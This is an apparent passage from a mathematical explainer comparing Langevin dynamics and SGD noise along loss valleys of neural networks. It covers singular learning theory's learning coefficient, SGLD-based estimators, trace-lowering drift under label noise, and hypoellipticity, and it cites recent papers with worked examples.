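A curved valley can be wider in some places than in others. Measure the position along it by arc length s, and let H⊥(s) be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in the r transverse directions. Near the floor the excess loss is about ½yᵀH⊥(s)y, and integrating exp(−½n yᵀH⊥(s)y) over y gives (2π/n)^(r/2)/√det H⊥(s). With a flat prior, the posterior density along the valley is therefore

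ρ(s) ∝ 1/√det H⊥(s),

to leading order in n. In the two-weight network, the transverse curvature at (2, 0.5) is 4.25/2 times that at (1, 1), so the posterior density per unit length is √(4.25/2) ≈ 1.46 times as high at (1, 1). More data does not strengthen this preference, because λ is ½ at both points and the curvature enters only the constant.

The preference also depends on the choice of coordinates, since a prior that is flat in u and w is not flat in their logarithms. A smooth, invertible change of variables near the minimum changes a valley's length and transverse curvature, but Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change λ.

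### How isotropic noise covers a valley

The equilibrium distribution of Langevin dynamics at temperature T = 1/n is the posterior with a flat prior, so in the long run the dynamics reproduces all of these weights. Along a flat direction the drift is zero, and the variance of the position after time t is 2Tt. At T = 0.0005, 10,000 steps of size 0.1 give a standard deviation of about 1, which is the spread found earlier, and spreading ten times as far takes a hundred times as long.

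If the valley ends in walls at x = 0 and x = ℓ, the slowest-fading unevenness in the distribution shrinks by a factor of e every ℓ²/(π²T) units of time. For ℓ = 10 this is about 20,000 units of time, or 200,000 steps. *Poincare Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures* (2025) proves a similar result for a class of smooth losses whose minima form a connected set. At low temperature, the convergence time is of order 1/T, up to logarithmic factors. It also depends on the shape of the set, through the spectrum of the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which governs how heat spreads over a curved surface.

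Langevin dynamics takes far longer to cross between separate minima than to move along a valley floor, which has no barriers and only distance to cover. The time to climb over a barrier of height ΔL is of order exp(ΔL/T). At T = 0.0005, a barrier of only 0.01 gives a factor of e²⁰, or about 500 million. The convergence proof covers only isotropic noise, and extending it to other kinds of noise is future work.

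Now let the width vary, with L = ½h(x)y². The Langevin equations are

dx = −½h′(x)y² dt + √(2T) dW₁,
dy = −h(x)y dt + √(2T) dW₂.

Suppose that y settles much faster than x moves. At a given x, its variance is then T/h(x), since the noise adds variance at rate 2T and the drift removes it at rate 2h times the current variance. Replacing y² by this average gives the slow motion along the valley,

dx = −(T/2)(log h)′ dt + √(2T) dW₁.

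The first term is the entropic drift. The floor itself is level, but the noise keeps y away from zero, and off the floor the loss slopes towards the wider part of the valley. The second term is ordinary diffusion at full strength. Together they have an equilibrium density proportional to exp(−½ log h) = 1/√h, which matches the posterior density above. (Fisher-shaped noise also produces a drift in this valley, but to leading order it lacks the diffusion along the floor.)

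The entropic drift is weak compared with diffusion over short distances. If h(x) = eˣ, the drift is a constant −T/2. At T = 0.0005, after a time of 1,000, the drift has shifted the parameter by 0.25, while diffusion has spread it by about one. The shift overtakes the spread only after a time of 8/T = 16,000, when both are four units and the curvature has changed by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Lowering the temperature slows both effects equally, so the shift still overtakes the spread at four units.

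### Where valleys cross

The calculation of the entropic drift assumes that the transverse curvature never reaches zero. At a crossing it does. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies Langevin dynamics on any non-negative analytic loss, starting on the set where the loss is zero. He lets the temperature go to zero while speeding up the clock to compensate. In his time τ = Tt, the motion is

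dX = −(1/T)∇V dτ + √2 dB,

where V is now the loss and B is Brownian motion. Diffusion along the zero set then has the same speed at every temperature, while the pull back towards the set becomes stronger and stronger.

His main example is V = x₁^(2k₁) · x₂^(2k₂), with positive integers k₁ and k₂. The loss is zero on both coordinate axes. Suppose that the process starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The coordinate x₂ stays close to zero, at a distance of order T^(1/(2k₂)), and settles almost at once for each value of x₁. While it fluctuates, V/T averages 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁. The drift of x₁ is −(V/T)(2k₁/x₁), so on average

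dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dτ + √2 dB₁.

This is the equation of a Bessel process of dimension 1 − k₁/k₂. When the dimension is a whole number, a Bessel process describes the distance of a Brownian particle from the origin in a space of that dimension. The equation also makes sense for other dimensions, and below one its drift points towards the origin. Here the dimension is always below one, so the process reaches the crossing. By the same argument, the process along the x₂-axis has dimension 1 − k₂/k₁.

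If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, then V = x₁⁴x₂². The x₁-axis has a quadratic cross-section and a local learning coefficient of ½, while the x₂-axis has a quartic cross-section and a coefficient of ¼. A process that starts on the x₁-axis has dimension −1 along it. From a distance of 1, it reaches the origin in an average time of ½ on Larsson's clock, or 1,000 units of ordinary time at T = 0.0005. It then continues along the x₂-axis with dimension ½. It can pass through the origin repeatedly, but it never returns to the x₁-axis. The process has therefore moved from a less singular valley to a more singular one, even though both have the same loss.

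Along the valley, the rule 1/√h gives a density proportional to 1/x₁² on the x₁-axis. Its integral diverges at the origin, which is why the process gets trapped there. On the x₂-axis the density is proportional to 1/√|x₂|, which has a finite integral near the origin, so the process does not get stuck.

If k₁ = k₂, the dimension is zero on both axes, so the process reaches the origin and stops there. The two-weight network with c = 0 has a loss of this form, so in the low-temperature limit Langevin dynamics should bring both weights to zero. At the origin, λ is the same as on the axes, but m is 2 instead of 1.

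However, the limit can be a poor guide to ordinary temperatures. For the loss a²b² on the square from −1 to 1, the equilibrium density concentrates slowly at the crossing. Integrating the density over the smaller square from −0.1 to 0.1, which takes up 1% of the area, gives about 10% of the probability at T = 0.0005 and still only about 55% at T = 10⁻⁸. Multiplicity enters the free energy as log log n, and its effect on the dynamics is correspondingly slow.

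For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the zero set into strata, each containing the points that share the same λ and m. He calls one stratum deeper than another if its volume shrinks more slowly as ε goes to zero, which means a smaller λ or, at equal λ, a larger m. His theorem concerns the Dirichlet form

E(f, g) = ∫ ∇f · ∇g e^(−V/T) dx,

which determines the Langevin process. After rescaling by T^(−λ)(log(1/T))^(1−m), the form converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone. The convergence holds for test functions whose gradients are tangent to the stratum and which vanish near any deeper stratum. The limiting form belongs to a random process with continuous paths in the stratum, and inside the region under study such a path can leave only by reaching a deeper one. The process thus appears to descend through ever more singular strata until it comes to the deepest one that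 it can reach along the zero set.

This theorem does not yet establish a result about training. Larsson does not prove weak convergence, in which the distribution of the actual Langevin paths approaches that of the limiting process. He also leaves open how to join the processes on different strata into one. For smooth valleys with positive curvature in every transverse direction, work from 2022 had already proved convergence to a limiting diffusion without requiring isotropic noise. Larsson's method relies on the symmetry of the Langevin process, meaning that in equilibrium it looks the same forwards and backwards in time. He notes that the method does not immediately cover noise with the covariance of the Hessian, a case he considers particularly interesting. The method also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

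Larsson suggests that the descent may help explain why stochastic gradient methods find singular solutions that generalise well. This mechanism is plausible for Langevin training, but the argument has a gap for plain SGD. The random part of the Bessel processes comes from noise along the valley, and minibatch sampling produces no such noise on the valley floor.

### Excess loss measures the learning coefficient

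The average of V/T in Larsson's example is a special case of a general identity. Let Z(T) be the integral of exp(−K/T) over the parameters. The volume law makes Z proportional to T^λ(log(1/T))^(m−1) at low temperature. The mean excess loss in equilibrium is

⟨K⟩ = T² d(log Z)/dT ≈ λT − (m − 1)T/log(1/T).

To leading order, the mean excess loss is thus λ times the temperature, so dividing it by T gives an estimate of λ. A quadratic direction contributes T/2 to the excess loss, as in the equipartition theorem. A direction in which the loss grows as y^(2k) contributes T/(2k), and a flat direction contributes nothing. The estimate converges slowly as T falls when m exceeds one. For a²b² on the square above, λ is 0.5, but the estimate is 0.39 at T = 0.0005.

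This identity is the basis of the estimator that Lau and colleagues propose for trained networks. For a minimum w*, they define

λ̂(w*) = nβ (⟨L(w)⟩ − L(w*)),

where L is the training loss and the average runs over the density proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). Without the γ term, this density is the Langevin equilibrium at temperature T = 1/(nβ). They set β to 1/log n, so with n = 50,000 examples the temperature is 0.0002, about eleven times that of the ordinary posterior. The training loss has random bumps because the training set is finite, and at β = 1 these would disturb the estimate by an amount that does not shrink as n grows. The higher temperature makes them matter less. Watanabe proved that the estimator is then asymptotically unbiased under his usual conditions, if sampling stays within a bounded neighbourhood in which no equally good point is more singular than w*.

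The γ term replaces the hard boundary of that neighbourhood. It pulls the sampler back towards w* and keeps it from diffusing down an endless valley. Along a flat direction, it limits the equilibrium spread to a standard deviation of 1/√γ. It also affects which directions count as curved. For a quadratic loss with curvatures hᵢ, the expected estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σᵢ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ).

A direction contributes nearly ½ to the estimate if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ), and almost nothing if it is well below. With n = 50,000, this threshold is 0.0002 for γ = 1 and 0.02 for γ = 100. Whether the estimator counts a sloppy direction as flat or curved therefore depends on the localisation strength γ, which the experimenter chooses. Lau and colleagues observe in their small examples that the estimate can be less accurate when the localisation is too strong.

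An estimate for a real network therefore depends on the scale at which it is measured. For a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights trained on images of handwritten digits, Lau and colleagues obtain λ̂ ≈ 1,000. A regular model of that size would have λ = 950,000. The choice of γ affects the exact estimate but is unlikely to explain so large a difference by itself.

### Sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

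For large networks, Lau and colleagues run Langevin dynamics with minibatch gradients, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). With step size s, the update is

w_new = w − (s/2)(nβ × minibatch gradient + γ(w − w*)) + Gaussian noise of variance s per coordinate.

SGLD also has minibatch noise, but its variance is proportional to s², while the variance of the added noise is proportional to s, so the added noise dominates when the steps are small. For instance, with n = 50,000, B = 100, single-example gradients of variance one and s = 10⁻⁶, the minibatch noise has about 5% of the variance of the added noise. Along a null direction, the only noise is the added noise. Plain SGD could not replace this sampler, because its noise would not have the strength that the identity requires in each direction.

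Lau and colleagues first tested the estimator on regression models with output w₁^(k₁) · w₂^(k₂) · x, where the correct output is zero and λ is the smaller of 1/(2k₁) and 1/(2k₂). They used 1,000 data points and ten repetitions, and compared SGLD with a slower, more careful sampling method.

| Product of weights | True λ | Careful sampler | SGLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁w₂³ | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| w₁w₂² | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
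| w₂ | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| w₁ | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The estimates rank the models correctly but are all too low. The careful sampler explored the posterior better, but its estimates were still too low, so poor exploration cannot fully explain the error.

Another test used a model with output (w₁ − 1)(w₁² + w₂²)²x. The loss is minimal on the line w₁ = 1, where λ = ½, and at the isolated origin, where λ = ¼. With enough data, the posterior puts more probability near the origin than near the entire line, and the ratio of the two probabilities grows as n^(1/4). Over 500 repetitions, the estimates of λ for the two regions clustered around the true values. A sampler confined near one minimum can therefore measure how singular that minimum is, even though it does not move between the regions and so does not measure how the posterior divides its probability between them.

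λ is rarely known for larger models. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) uses deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no nonlinear step in between. The two-weight network is the smallest example. These networks compute the same functions as a single matrix but have complicated sets of minima, and recent algebraic results give λ exactly at many of these minima. The paper tests five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, starting from the most singular minima. It also tests more typical minima, in networks with up to about 10,000 parameters.

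Each sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but for plain SGLD a significant fraction of the runs diverged at those same step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each coordinate of the gradient much as Adam does, performed best. It gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes and ranked networks by λ more reliably. It also failed visibly when the steps were too large, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. Hitchcock and Hoogland found similar stability advantages on a small language model, though no true λ is available there to check accuracy. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) likewise uses preconditioned SGLD to estimate λ̂ for transformers.

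Plain SGLD's estimates of λ were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most singular ones. The preconditioned sampler's estimates were too high at typical minima and varied less between runs. Slow relaxation could explain the low estimates. A run starts at w*, where the excess loss is zero, so stopping too early biases λ̂ downwards. At the temperature given above (0.0002), a direction with loss ½y² settles in about one unit of Langevin time, but one with loss y⁴ takes a few dozen.

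### Accurate estimates without full coverage

The sampler can estimate λ well without covering the valley. In the earlier run with n = 50,000 and s = 10⁻⁶, if γ = 1, a direction of curvature one settles within about 430 steps. Along a flat direction, the standard deviation is only 0.1 after 10,000 steps and takes millions of steps to approach its full value of one. The estimate of λ is still correct in a straight valley, because the transverse directions give the same excess loss at every point along it. The run measures the ½ log n that each curved direction adds to the free energy, but not the −log ℓ term.

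Existing theory does not guarantee full coverage either. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that proofs of global convergence for SGLD usually require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this condition fails whenever N is at least two. In discrete time, the weights can then diverge, and adding noise does not prevent this. For example, in the two-weight network with c = 0 and a mean square input of one, a gradient step of size 0.01 takes u = w = 20 to u = w = −60, and the next step takes both weights to 2,100.

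Sampling near w* avoids such distant regions in practice, and in the benchmark it recovers information about the local geometry. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard why this works as an open problem, including what determines a chain's "effective support", the region it actually explores. Isotropic noise makes the whole volume accessible in principle, but in a large network, a run of feasible length may cover only a small part of it.

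## How Fisher-shaped noise moves SGD along a valley without spreading it

Langevin noise causes both diffusion and drift along a valley. Fisher-shaped noise causes only the drift to leading order, because the drift comes from jitter across the valley. Plain SGD can therefore travel a long way along a valley, following a nearly predictable path towards points where the trace of the Hessian is smaller.

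### The same variance in every curved direction

Suppose that the loss is a quadratic bowl around w = 0 and that C = H, as in a model that reproduces the true distribution of labels, with plentiful data. Along a direction of curvature h, the SGD equation becomes

dw = −hw dt + √(ηh/B) dW.

The noise adds variance at rate ηh/B, and the drift removes it at rate 2h times the current variance. Starting from w = 0, the variance after time t is

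(η/2B)(1 − e^(−2ht)).

The variance under SGD levels off at η/2B, whatever the curvature h, because a steeper direction pulls the parameter back harder but also receives proportionally more noise. Langevin noise doesn't grow with h, so the variance it produces is (T/h)(1 − e^(−2ht)), which levels off at T/h. The table compares the two for η = 0.01, B = 10 and T = η/2B = 0.0005, after a time of 100 (10,000 steps) and in the long run.

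| Curvature h | SGD, t = 100 | Langevin, t = 100 | SGD, long run | Langevin, long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.00043 | 0.043 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | grows without limit |

The last row is the null direction, in which SGD stays exactly where it started.

Sloppy directions, where the Fisher matrix is small but not exactly zero, behave almost like null ones. With h = 10⁻⁶, SGD's standard deviation is about 0.0003 after 10,000 steps and takes a time of order 1/(2h), or 50 million steps, to approach its final value of 0.022. The Langevin equilibrium has a standard deviation of 22 in the same direction, so SGD leaves most of the posterior's width unexplored.

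Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, derive a variance of η/(B(2 − ηh)) for discrete steps, apart from the small factor for sampling without replacement. At η = 0.01, this is 0.5% above η/2B for h = 1 and twice η/2B for h = 100. The variance diverges at h = 200, where gradient descent becomes unstable even without noise.

The cancellation depends on C being proportional to H. If the noise grows as a power of the curvature greater than one, as in the layers that Zhang, Yang and Tu measured, flat directions have less variance than steep ones.

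### Excess loss measures the trace

A direction with curvature h and variance η/2B adds ½h × η/2B to the average loss. Summing over all directions gives

⟨L⟩ − L_min = (η/4B) tr H.

Under Langevin dynamics, every curved direction adds the same excess loss, T/2, so the total is proportional to the number of curved directions and equals λT. SGD instead gives every curved direction the same variance, so each direction adds excess loss in proportion to its curvature. For curvatures of 1 and 100 and the settings above, the excess loss is 0.0005 under Langevin dynamics and 0.025 under SGD. For curvatures of 1 and 0.01, it is still 0.0005 under Langevin dynamics but falls to 0.00025 under SGD.

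The estimator of the learning coefficient divides the excess loss by T, so for plain SGD it would yield ½ tr H. This trace can differ between points with the same λ. In the two-weight network with m = 1, it is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), although λ is ½ at both. Changing the units of the parameters also changes the trace but not λ.

The formula has a version that doesn't require C = H. For a quadratic bowl and any constant noise covariance C, taking the trace of HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C shows that SGD levels off at a mean excess loss of (η/4B) tr C, where tr C is the total strength of the noise.

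Minima flatter than quadratic show the difference more starkly. In the model with output w²x, the excess loss is ½mw⁴ and the noise variance near w = 0 is about 4σ²mw². With σ² = m = 1, the SGD equation is

dw = −2w³ dt + 2√(η/B) w dW.

Because the noise is proportional to w, it lowers log |w| at an average rate of 2η/B, by Itô's lemma (the chain rule for random processes). In the long run, w and the excess loss both shrink to zero, consistent with tr H = 0 at w = 0. Under Langevin dynamics, an excess loss of T/4 remains. *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima* (2026) covers an intermediate case, where the noise has a limiting covariance that may be degenerate but need not vanish at the minimum. In that case, if the loss grows as the pth power of the distance from the minimum, SGD's typical distance is of order η^(1/p), or √η in a quadratic bowl.

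### Drift along a bent valley

Now let the valley change width along its length, with L = ½h(x)y² and noise only in y, of variance h(x) per example. The SGD equations are

dx = −½h′(x)y² dt,
dy = −h(x)y dt + √(ηh(x)/B) dW.

As with Langevin noise, the jitter in y makes x drift towards the wider part of the valley. Replacing y² by its average, which is now η/2B, gives

dx/dt = −(η/4B) h′(x).

In this valley, h is the trace of the Hessian, so SGD moves down the gradient of the trace at a speed proportional to the noise scale. Each step moves x by −(η²/4B)h′(x). One factor of η comes from the step size and the other from the variance of y.

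Isotropic noise produces an entropic drift of −(T/2)(log h)′, which for T = η/2B equals −(η/4B)h′/h. SGD's drift has the same direction but is h times as large, so it is stronger in steep parts of the valley and weaker in flat ones. In the earlier example with h(x) = eˣ and T = 0.0005, Langevin dynamics drifts by four units in a time of 16,000 and spreads by the same amount. In that time, SGD with η/2B = T drifts by only log 5, or about 1.6, because it slows down as the valley widens. Its averaged equation has no random term, so it gives no spread.

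### How much randomness reaches the floor

Averaging removed two small sources of randomness along the valley. One is that y² fluctuates around its average, which makes the drift uneven. For this noise, y² has a variance of 2(η/2B)², and its fluctuations die away as e^(−2ht). Adding up their effect on x, we find that the variance of x grows at the rate

(η/B)² h′(x)²/(8h(x)).

The other source is noise along x at points off the floor. Suppose the single-example gradients there have variance ay² along x, for some constant a. Since y² averages η/(2B), this noise adds variance to x at the rate a(η/B)²/2.

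Both rates are of order (η/B)², while the drift is of order η/B. The drift takes a time of order B/η to move x by a distance of order one. In that time, the random terms add a variance of order η/B, which goes to zero with the learning rate. Langevin motion doesn't become more predictable in this way, because its drift and diffusion both scale with T.

The model with output wx₁ + uwx₂ from the previous sections has both sources of randomness. With m = σ² = 1, its average loss is ½(1 + u²)w² plus a constant, so the valley floor is the line w = 0 and the curvature across it is h(u) = 1 + u². The drift formula gives du/dt = −(η/2B)u, so SGD approaches the flattest point, u = 0. With η = 0.01 and B = 10, it takes 200,000 steps (a time of 2,000) to move from u = 1 to u = 0.37.

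In this model, the same minibatches cause the fluctuations of w² and the noise along u, and the two partly cancel. With both included, the variance of u grows at a rate of (η/B)²/(2(1 + u²)). After 200,000 steps, runs that start at u = 1 have therefore moved by 0.63 but are about 0.02 apart. Langevin dynamics at T = 0.0005 spreads them by about 1.4 in the same time. In the long run, SGD stays near u = 0 with a variance of η/2B, the same as in any other curved direction, while Langevin dynamics keeps diffusing along the whole line.

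A learning rate ten times smaller reduces the spread at u = 0.37 to about 0.006, but SGD needs a hundred times as many steps to reach that point. At large noise scales, the spread is no longer negligible. For η/B = 0.1, the long-run standard deviation is about 0.22. So the small-noise limit doesn't rule out the steadily growing variance that *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports along nearly flat directions of trained networks.

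### A model with weak noise along the valley

Yang, Tang and Tu (2022), in *Stochastic gradient descent introduces an effective landscape-dependent regularization favoring flat solutions*, study the same valley with a little noise along it. They write the loss as y²/(2F(x)²), where F(x) = 1/√h(x) is the flatness (not the Fisher matrix). In their simplest model, they choose the noise by hand, with constant strength Δ across the valley and weaker strength Δ/κ along it, where κ > 1.

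The steady state then has the form exp(−L_eff/Δ), where L_eff is the loss plus Δ(1 − κ) log F(x), a term that is lower where the valley is flatter. Integrating over y gives a density along the valley proportional to F(x)^κ. For κ = 1 this is 1/√h, the Bayesian density. For κ = 10 it is h⁻⁵, so a point with 2.125 times the curvature of another has 1/43 of its density. Under isotropic noise, it would have 1/1.46 of the density.

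The drift along x doesn't depend on κ, because it comes only from the noise across the valley. Increasing κ weakens the diffusion that carries x back to sharper places, so the density concentrates where the valley is flattest. Noise along x that vanishes on the valley floor corresponds to infinite κ there. Varying κ therefore takes the model from Langevin dynamics to drift without diffusion, although its constant Δ makes the drift follow log h instead of h.

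In a more realistic version, each minibatch loss is the average loss shifted in parameter space by a small random amount of variance 2σ. The noise covariance is then 2σH², which has no component along a perfectly flat floor. Yang and colleagues add a slight slope along the valley, so that its lowest point, x = 0, is sharper than two nearby points with slightly higher loss. SGD settles at the lowest point when ησ is small, but moves to the flatter points when ησ exceeds a threshold.

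The averaged drift alone predicts this threshold. With noise 2σH², the variance of y is about ησh, so the noise pushes x away from the sharp point at a rate proportional to ησ, while the slope pulls it back at a fixed rate. For their main example with η = 0.04, the two rates balance at σ = 0.0125, and the simulations changed behaviour at 0.0105. Well above the threshold, the variance along the valley grew as σ² while the variance across it grew as σ, as expected if randomness along the valley is a higher-order effect.

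Yang and colleagues also find that the steady state of SGD is not an equilibrium. Probability keeps circulating around the final solution in closed loops, whereas Langevin dynamics has no such currents once it has settled. The effective loss therefore describes where SGD spends its time but not how it moves there.

### Trace and determinant

A valley with several transverse directions can become flatter in one and steeper in another, so its width is no longer a single number. Wei and Schwab prove that SGD then lowers the sum of the curvatures. They assume that C is proportional to H, that the transverse directions have settled, and that the Hessian's eigenvectors hardly rotate over one step. To leading order, the trace then changes in each step by an average of

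−(η²/4B) |∇ tr H|²,

where the gradient is taken along the valley. This follows from the drift formula by the chain rule. To test the dependence on η, they trained a four-parameter model in which the curvatures change at a constant rate along the valley. The change in the trace over 1,000 steps was proportional to η², as the formula predicts.

Isotropic noise in the transverse directions lowers the determinant of H instead of the trace. The posterior density along a valley is proportional to 1/√det H⊥, so isotropic noise drives the parameters towards where the posterior density is highest. Fisher-shaped noise can drive them away from there. Suppose the two transverse curvatures are 1 and 100 at one end of a valley and 40 and 40 at the other. The trace falls from 101 to 80, while the determinant rises from 100 to 1,600. SGD with Fisher-shaped noise therefore drifts towards the second end,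 although the posterior density is four times as high at the first.

Wei and Schwab built a toy loss in which trace and determinant tend to move in opposite directions. SGD noise lowered the trace, and isotropic noise lowered the determinant. They confined the isotropic noise to the transverse directions, so neither kind of noise caused diffusion along the valley. Whether the trace or the determinant falls therefore depends on the shape of the noise across the valley, not on whether there is noise along it.

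### The general theorem for small learning rates

The calculations so far rely on straight valley floors and on replacing y² by its average. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, prove a result for curved floors and any noise covariance. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every transverse direction, and that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps reaches the surface from any nearby point.

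Their proof tracks a projected position Φ(w), the point in the valley where noiseless gradient descent from w would end. Moving downhill doesn't change this endpoint, so the strong pull back towards the floor drops out of the equation for Φ, leaving only the effects of the noise. These are weak enough that Φ takes about 1/η² steps to move a fixed distance, or a time of order 1/η in the time units used here. Katzenberger proved a limit theorem in 1991 for random processes with such a strong pull. Li, Wang and Arora adapt it to SGD and calculate the derivatives of Φ from those of the loss.

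In the limit of small η, the motion along the valley has these parts:

- a diffusion, whose covariance is the noise covariance projected onto the directions along the valley;
- a correction that keeps this diffusion on the surface where the surface bends;
- a drift caused by the noise across the valley;
- a drift caused by any correlation between the noise along the valley and the noise across it.

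If the noise has no variance along the valley, its components along and across the valley are uncorrelated. Only the drift from the transverse noise then remains, so the limit is a deterministic flow. The noise has no variance along any valley of a realizable model, because every single-example gradient on the valley floor is orthogonal to the floor. The limit therefore has no diffusion even if C is not proportional to H, but the direction of the flow depends on the shape of C.

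*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes that direction. Let S be the covariance of the transverse jitter, which solves HS + SH = (η/B)C. The jitter raises the average loss by ½ tr(HS), and SGD drifts along the valley in the direction that lowers this quantity with S held fixed. If C = H, the jitter has variance η/(2B) in every transverse direction, so the drift lowers tr(H). If the noise is isotropic, S is proportional to the inverse of H, so the drift lowers log det H. In this case SGD also still diffuses along the valley, as Brownian motion on the surface.

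In an example from the same paper, the valley is an ellipse. The loss is ½(p²/a² + q²/b² − 1 − δ)², where p and q are coordinates along the ellipse's axes and δ is +0.5 or −0.5 at random at each step. On the ellipse, the trace is 4(p²/a⁴ + q²/b⁴). For a = 2 and b = 1, it falls from 4 at the ends of the short axis to 1 at the ends of the long axis. SGD moves to one of the two flattest points and stays close to it, whereas the Bayesian density covers the whole ellipse and is only twice as high at the flattest points as at the sharpest.

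The theorem requires the Hessian to have the same rank everywhere on the surface, so it doesn't apply where valleys cross. Larsson's result allows crossings but requires isotropic noise. Neither result covers Fisher-shaped noise at the singular points where the learning coefficient changes.

### Label noise and the flow that lowers the trace

The ellipse is an example of label noise, a training method that adds a fresh random error to the label at every step. Suppose the error is +δ or −δ with equal probability and the network fits all the clean labels exactly. For squared loss, the gradient on one example is then ±δ∇fᵢ, so the noise covariance is δ²H. A large enough network could fit fixed label errors and remove the noise, but it cannot fit errors that change at every step.

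Blanc, Gupta and colleagues showed in 2020 that label noise makes SGD drift towards a smaller trace. Their analysis covered about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the parameters move by a distance of order η^(0.4), so in the limit of small η it describes no movement at all. In 2021, Damian, Ma and Lee joined many such short stretches into a guarantee that SGD finds a near-stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. They also extended the analysis to other losses, including the logistic loss. Li, Wang and Arora obtain the whole path over 1/η² steps. In the notation used here, with Y for the position on the valley floor, it is

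dY/dt = −(ηδ²/4B) × (gradient of tr H along the valley).

They apply this to a linear regression in which only a few of the d inputs matter. The model replaces each coefficient with uⱼ² − vⱼ², so many settings of u and v give the same predictions. For inputs of +1 or −1, the trace is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all j. For a given coefficient cⱼ, the smallest possible uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |cⱼ|. The flow therefore leads to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, a standard way of recovering sparse coefficients.

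If k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, gradient descent with noise recovers them with high probability from almost any starting point, using on the order of k log d examples. Without noise, it does much worse from a large, balanced starting point, where the model behaves almost like its linear approximation. For n examples with normally distributed inputs, its expected error is then at least (1 − n/d) times the sum of the squared true coefficients. With 100 examples and 10,000 coefficients, the expected error is at least 99% of that sum.

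The advantage here comes from a deterministic flow, so SGD can select a solution that generalises well without sampling a volume of solutions. The proof covers one simple model and infinitesimal learning rates, but it shows that the success of noisy training alone is not evidence for Bayesian sampling.

Without label noise, a network that fits every example has no minibatch noise on the valley floor, so the flow also stops. In *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) find that, for small step sizes, label noise and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) move the parameters along the zero-loss set on two different time scales. Plain minibatch noise does not move them on either time scale.

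*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) finds the same contrast in networks without nonlinear steps, which learn the components of the correct linear map one after another. The diffusion along a component vanishes once the network has learned it, unless the labels are noisy. In that case, some diffusion remains, and its strength no longer depends on the position but still differs between directions.

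### How noise in one direction can reach another

In a large network, most directions receive no noise in any given step. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025) point out in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* that C has rank at most n − 1, because the deviations of the n single-example gradients from their average add up to zero. With 50,000 examples and two million parameters, at least 1,950,001 directions are free of noise at every point. The parameters can still spread in those directions, because the drift can carry randomness from one direction into another, an effect called hypoellipticity.

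For example, in a quadratic bowl with curvatures 1 and 2 along its two axes, constant noise that acts only along the diagonal (1, 1) first spreads the parameters along this diagonal. But the drift shrinks one coordinate faster than the other, which turns the spread away from the diagonal. In the steady state, the variance along (1, −1) is 1/17 of the variance along (1, 1), although no noise acts along (1, −1). If the curvatures were equal, the drift would shrink both coordinates at the same rate, and the variance along (1, −1) would stay at zero.

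In a quadratic bowl with constant noise, the noise reaches every direction exactly when no eigenvector of H lies in the null space of C. This is the simplest form of Hörmander's condition. If it holds and all curvatures are positive, the distribution settles into a Gaussian that spreads in every direction. If an eigenvector of H does lie in the null space of C, motion along it doesn't depend on the noisy directions, so noise never affects it.

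A null direction on the floor of a realizable valley fails this test because it is an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue zero and also a null direction of C. In the quadratic approximation, the drift therefore carries no randomness into it. A bent valley can still satisfy the more general version of Hörmander's condition, because the drift along x depends on y². But if the noise acts only in y, the velocity −½h′(x)y² always points towards lower h, where the valley is flatter. The noise randomizes the speed along x but not the direction, so SGD doesn't explore the valley both ways even where hypoellipticity gives x a smooth distribution.

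Barbieri and colleagues also analyse a quadratic bowl where Hörmander's condition fails. They assume that the parameters split into two groups that don't affect each other, a noisy one that satisfies the condition and a noiseless one, and that the loss curves upwards in both. The distribution then converges exponentially fast to a Gaussian in the noisy group times a point mass at the minimum in the noiseless group. A realizable valley differs because its null directions have no curvature to pull the parameters to one point. The table gives the outcome for a single direction that doesn't interact with the others.

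| Noise along the direction | Curvature | Long-run distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | Gaussian around the minimum |
| No | Positive | All probability at the minimum |
| Yes | Zero | None, because the variance grows without limit |
| No | Zero | The distribution at the start |

In the last case, any spread between runs comes from their different starting points or from the path by which they reached the valley.

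Barbieri and colleagues prove that SGD's continuous-time equation has at least one steady state when the noise depends on the position. They assume that the noise is bounded and varies smoothly enough, and that far from the origin the loss pulls the parameters inwards at least in proportion to the distance. The last assumption excludes an endless valley. Their proof adds isotropic noise of strength δ, which guarantees a unique steady state by an existing theorem, and then lets δ go to zero.

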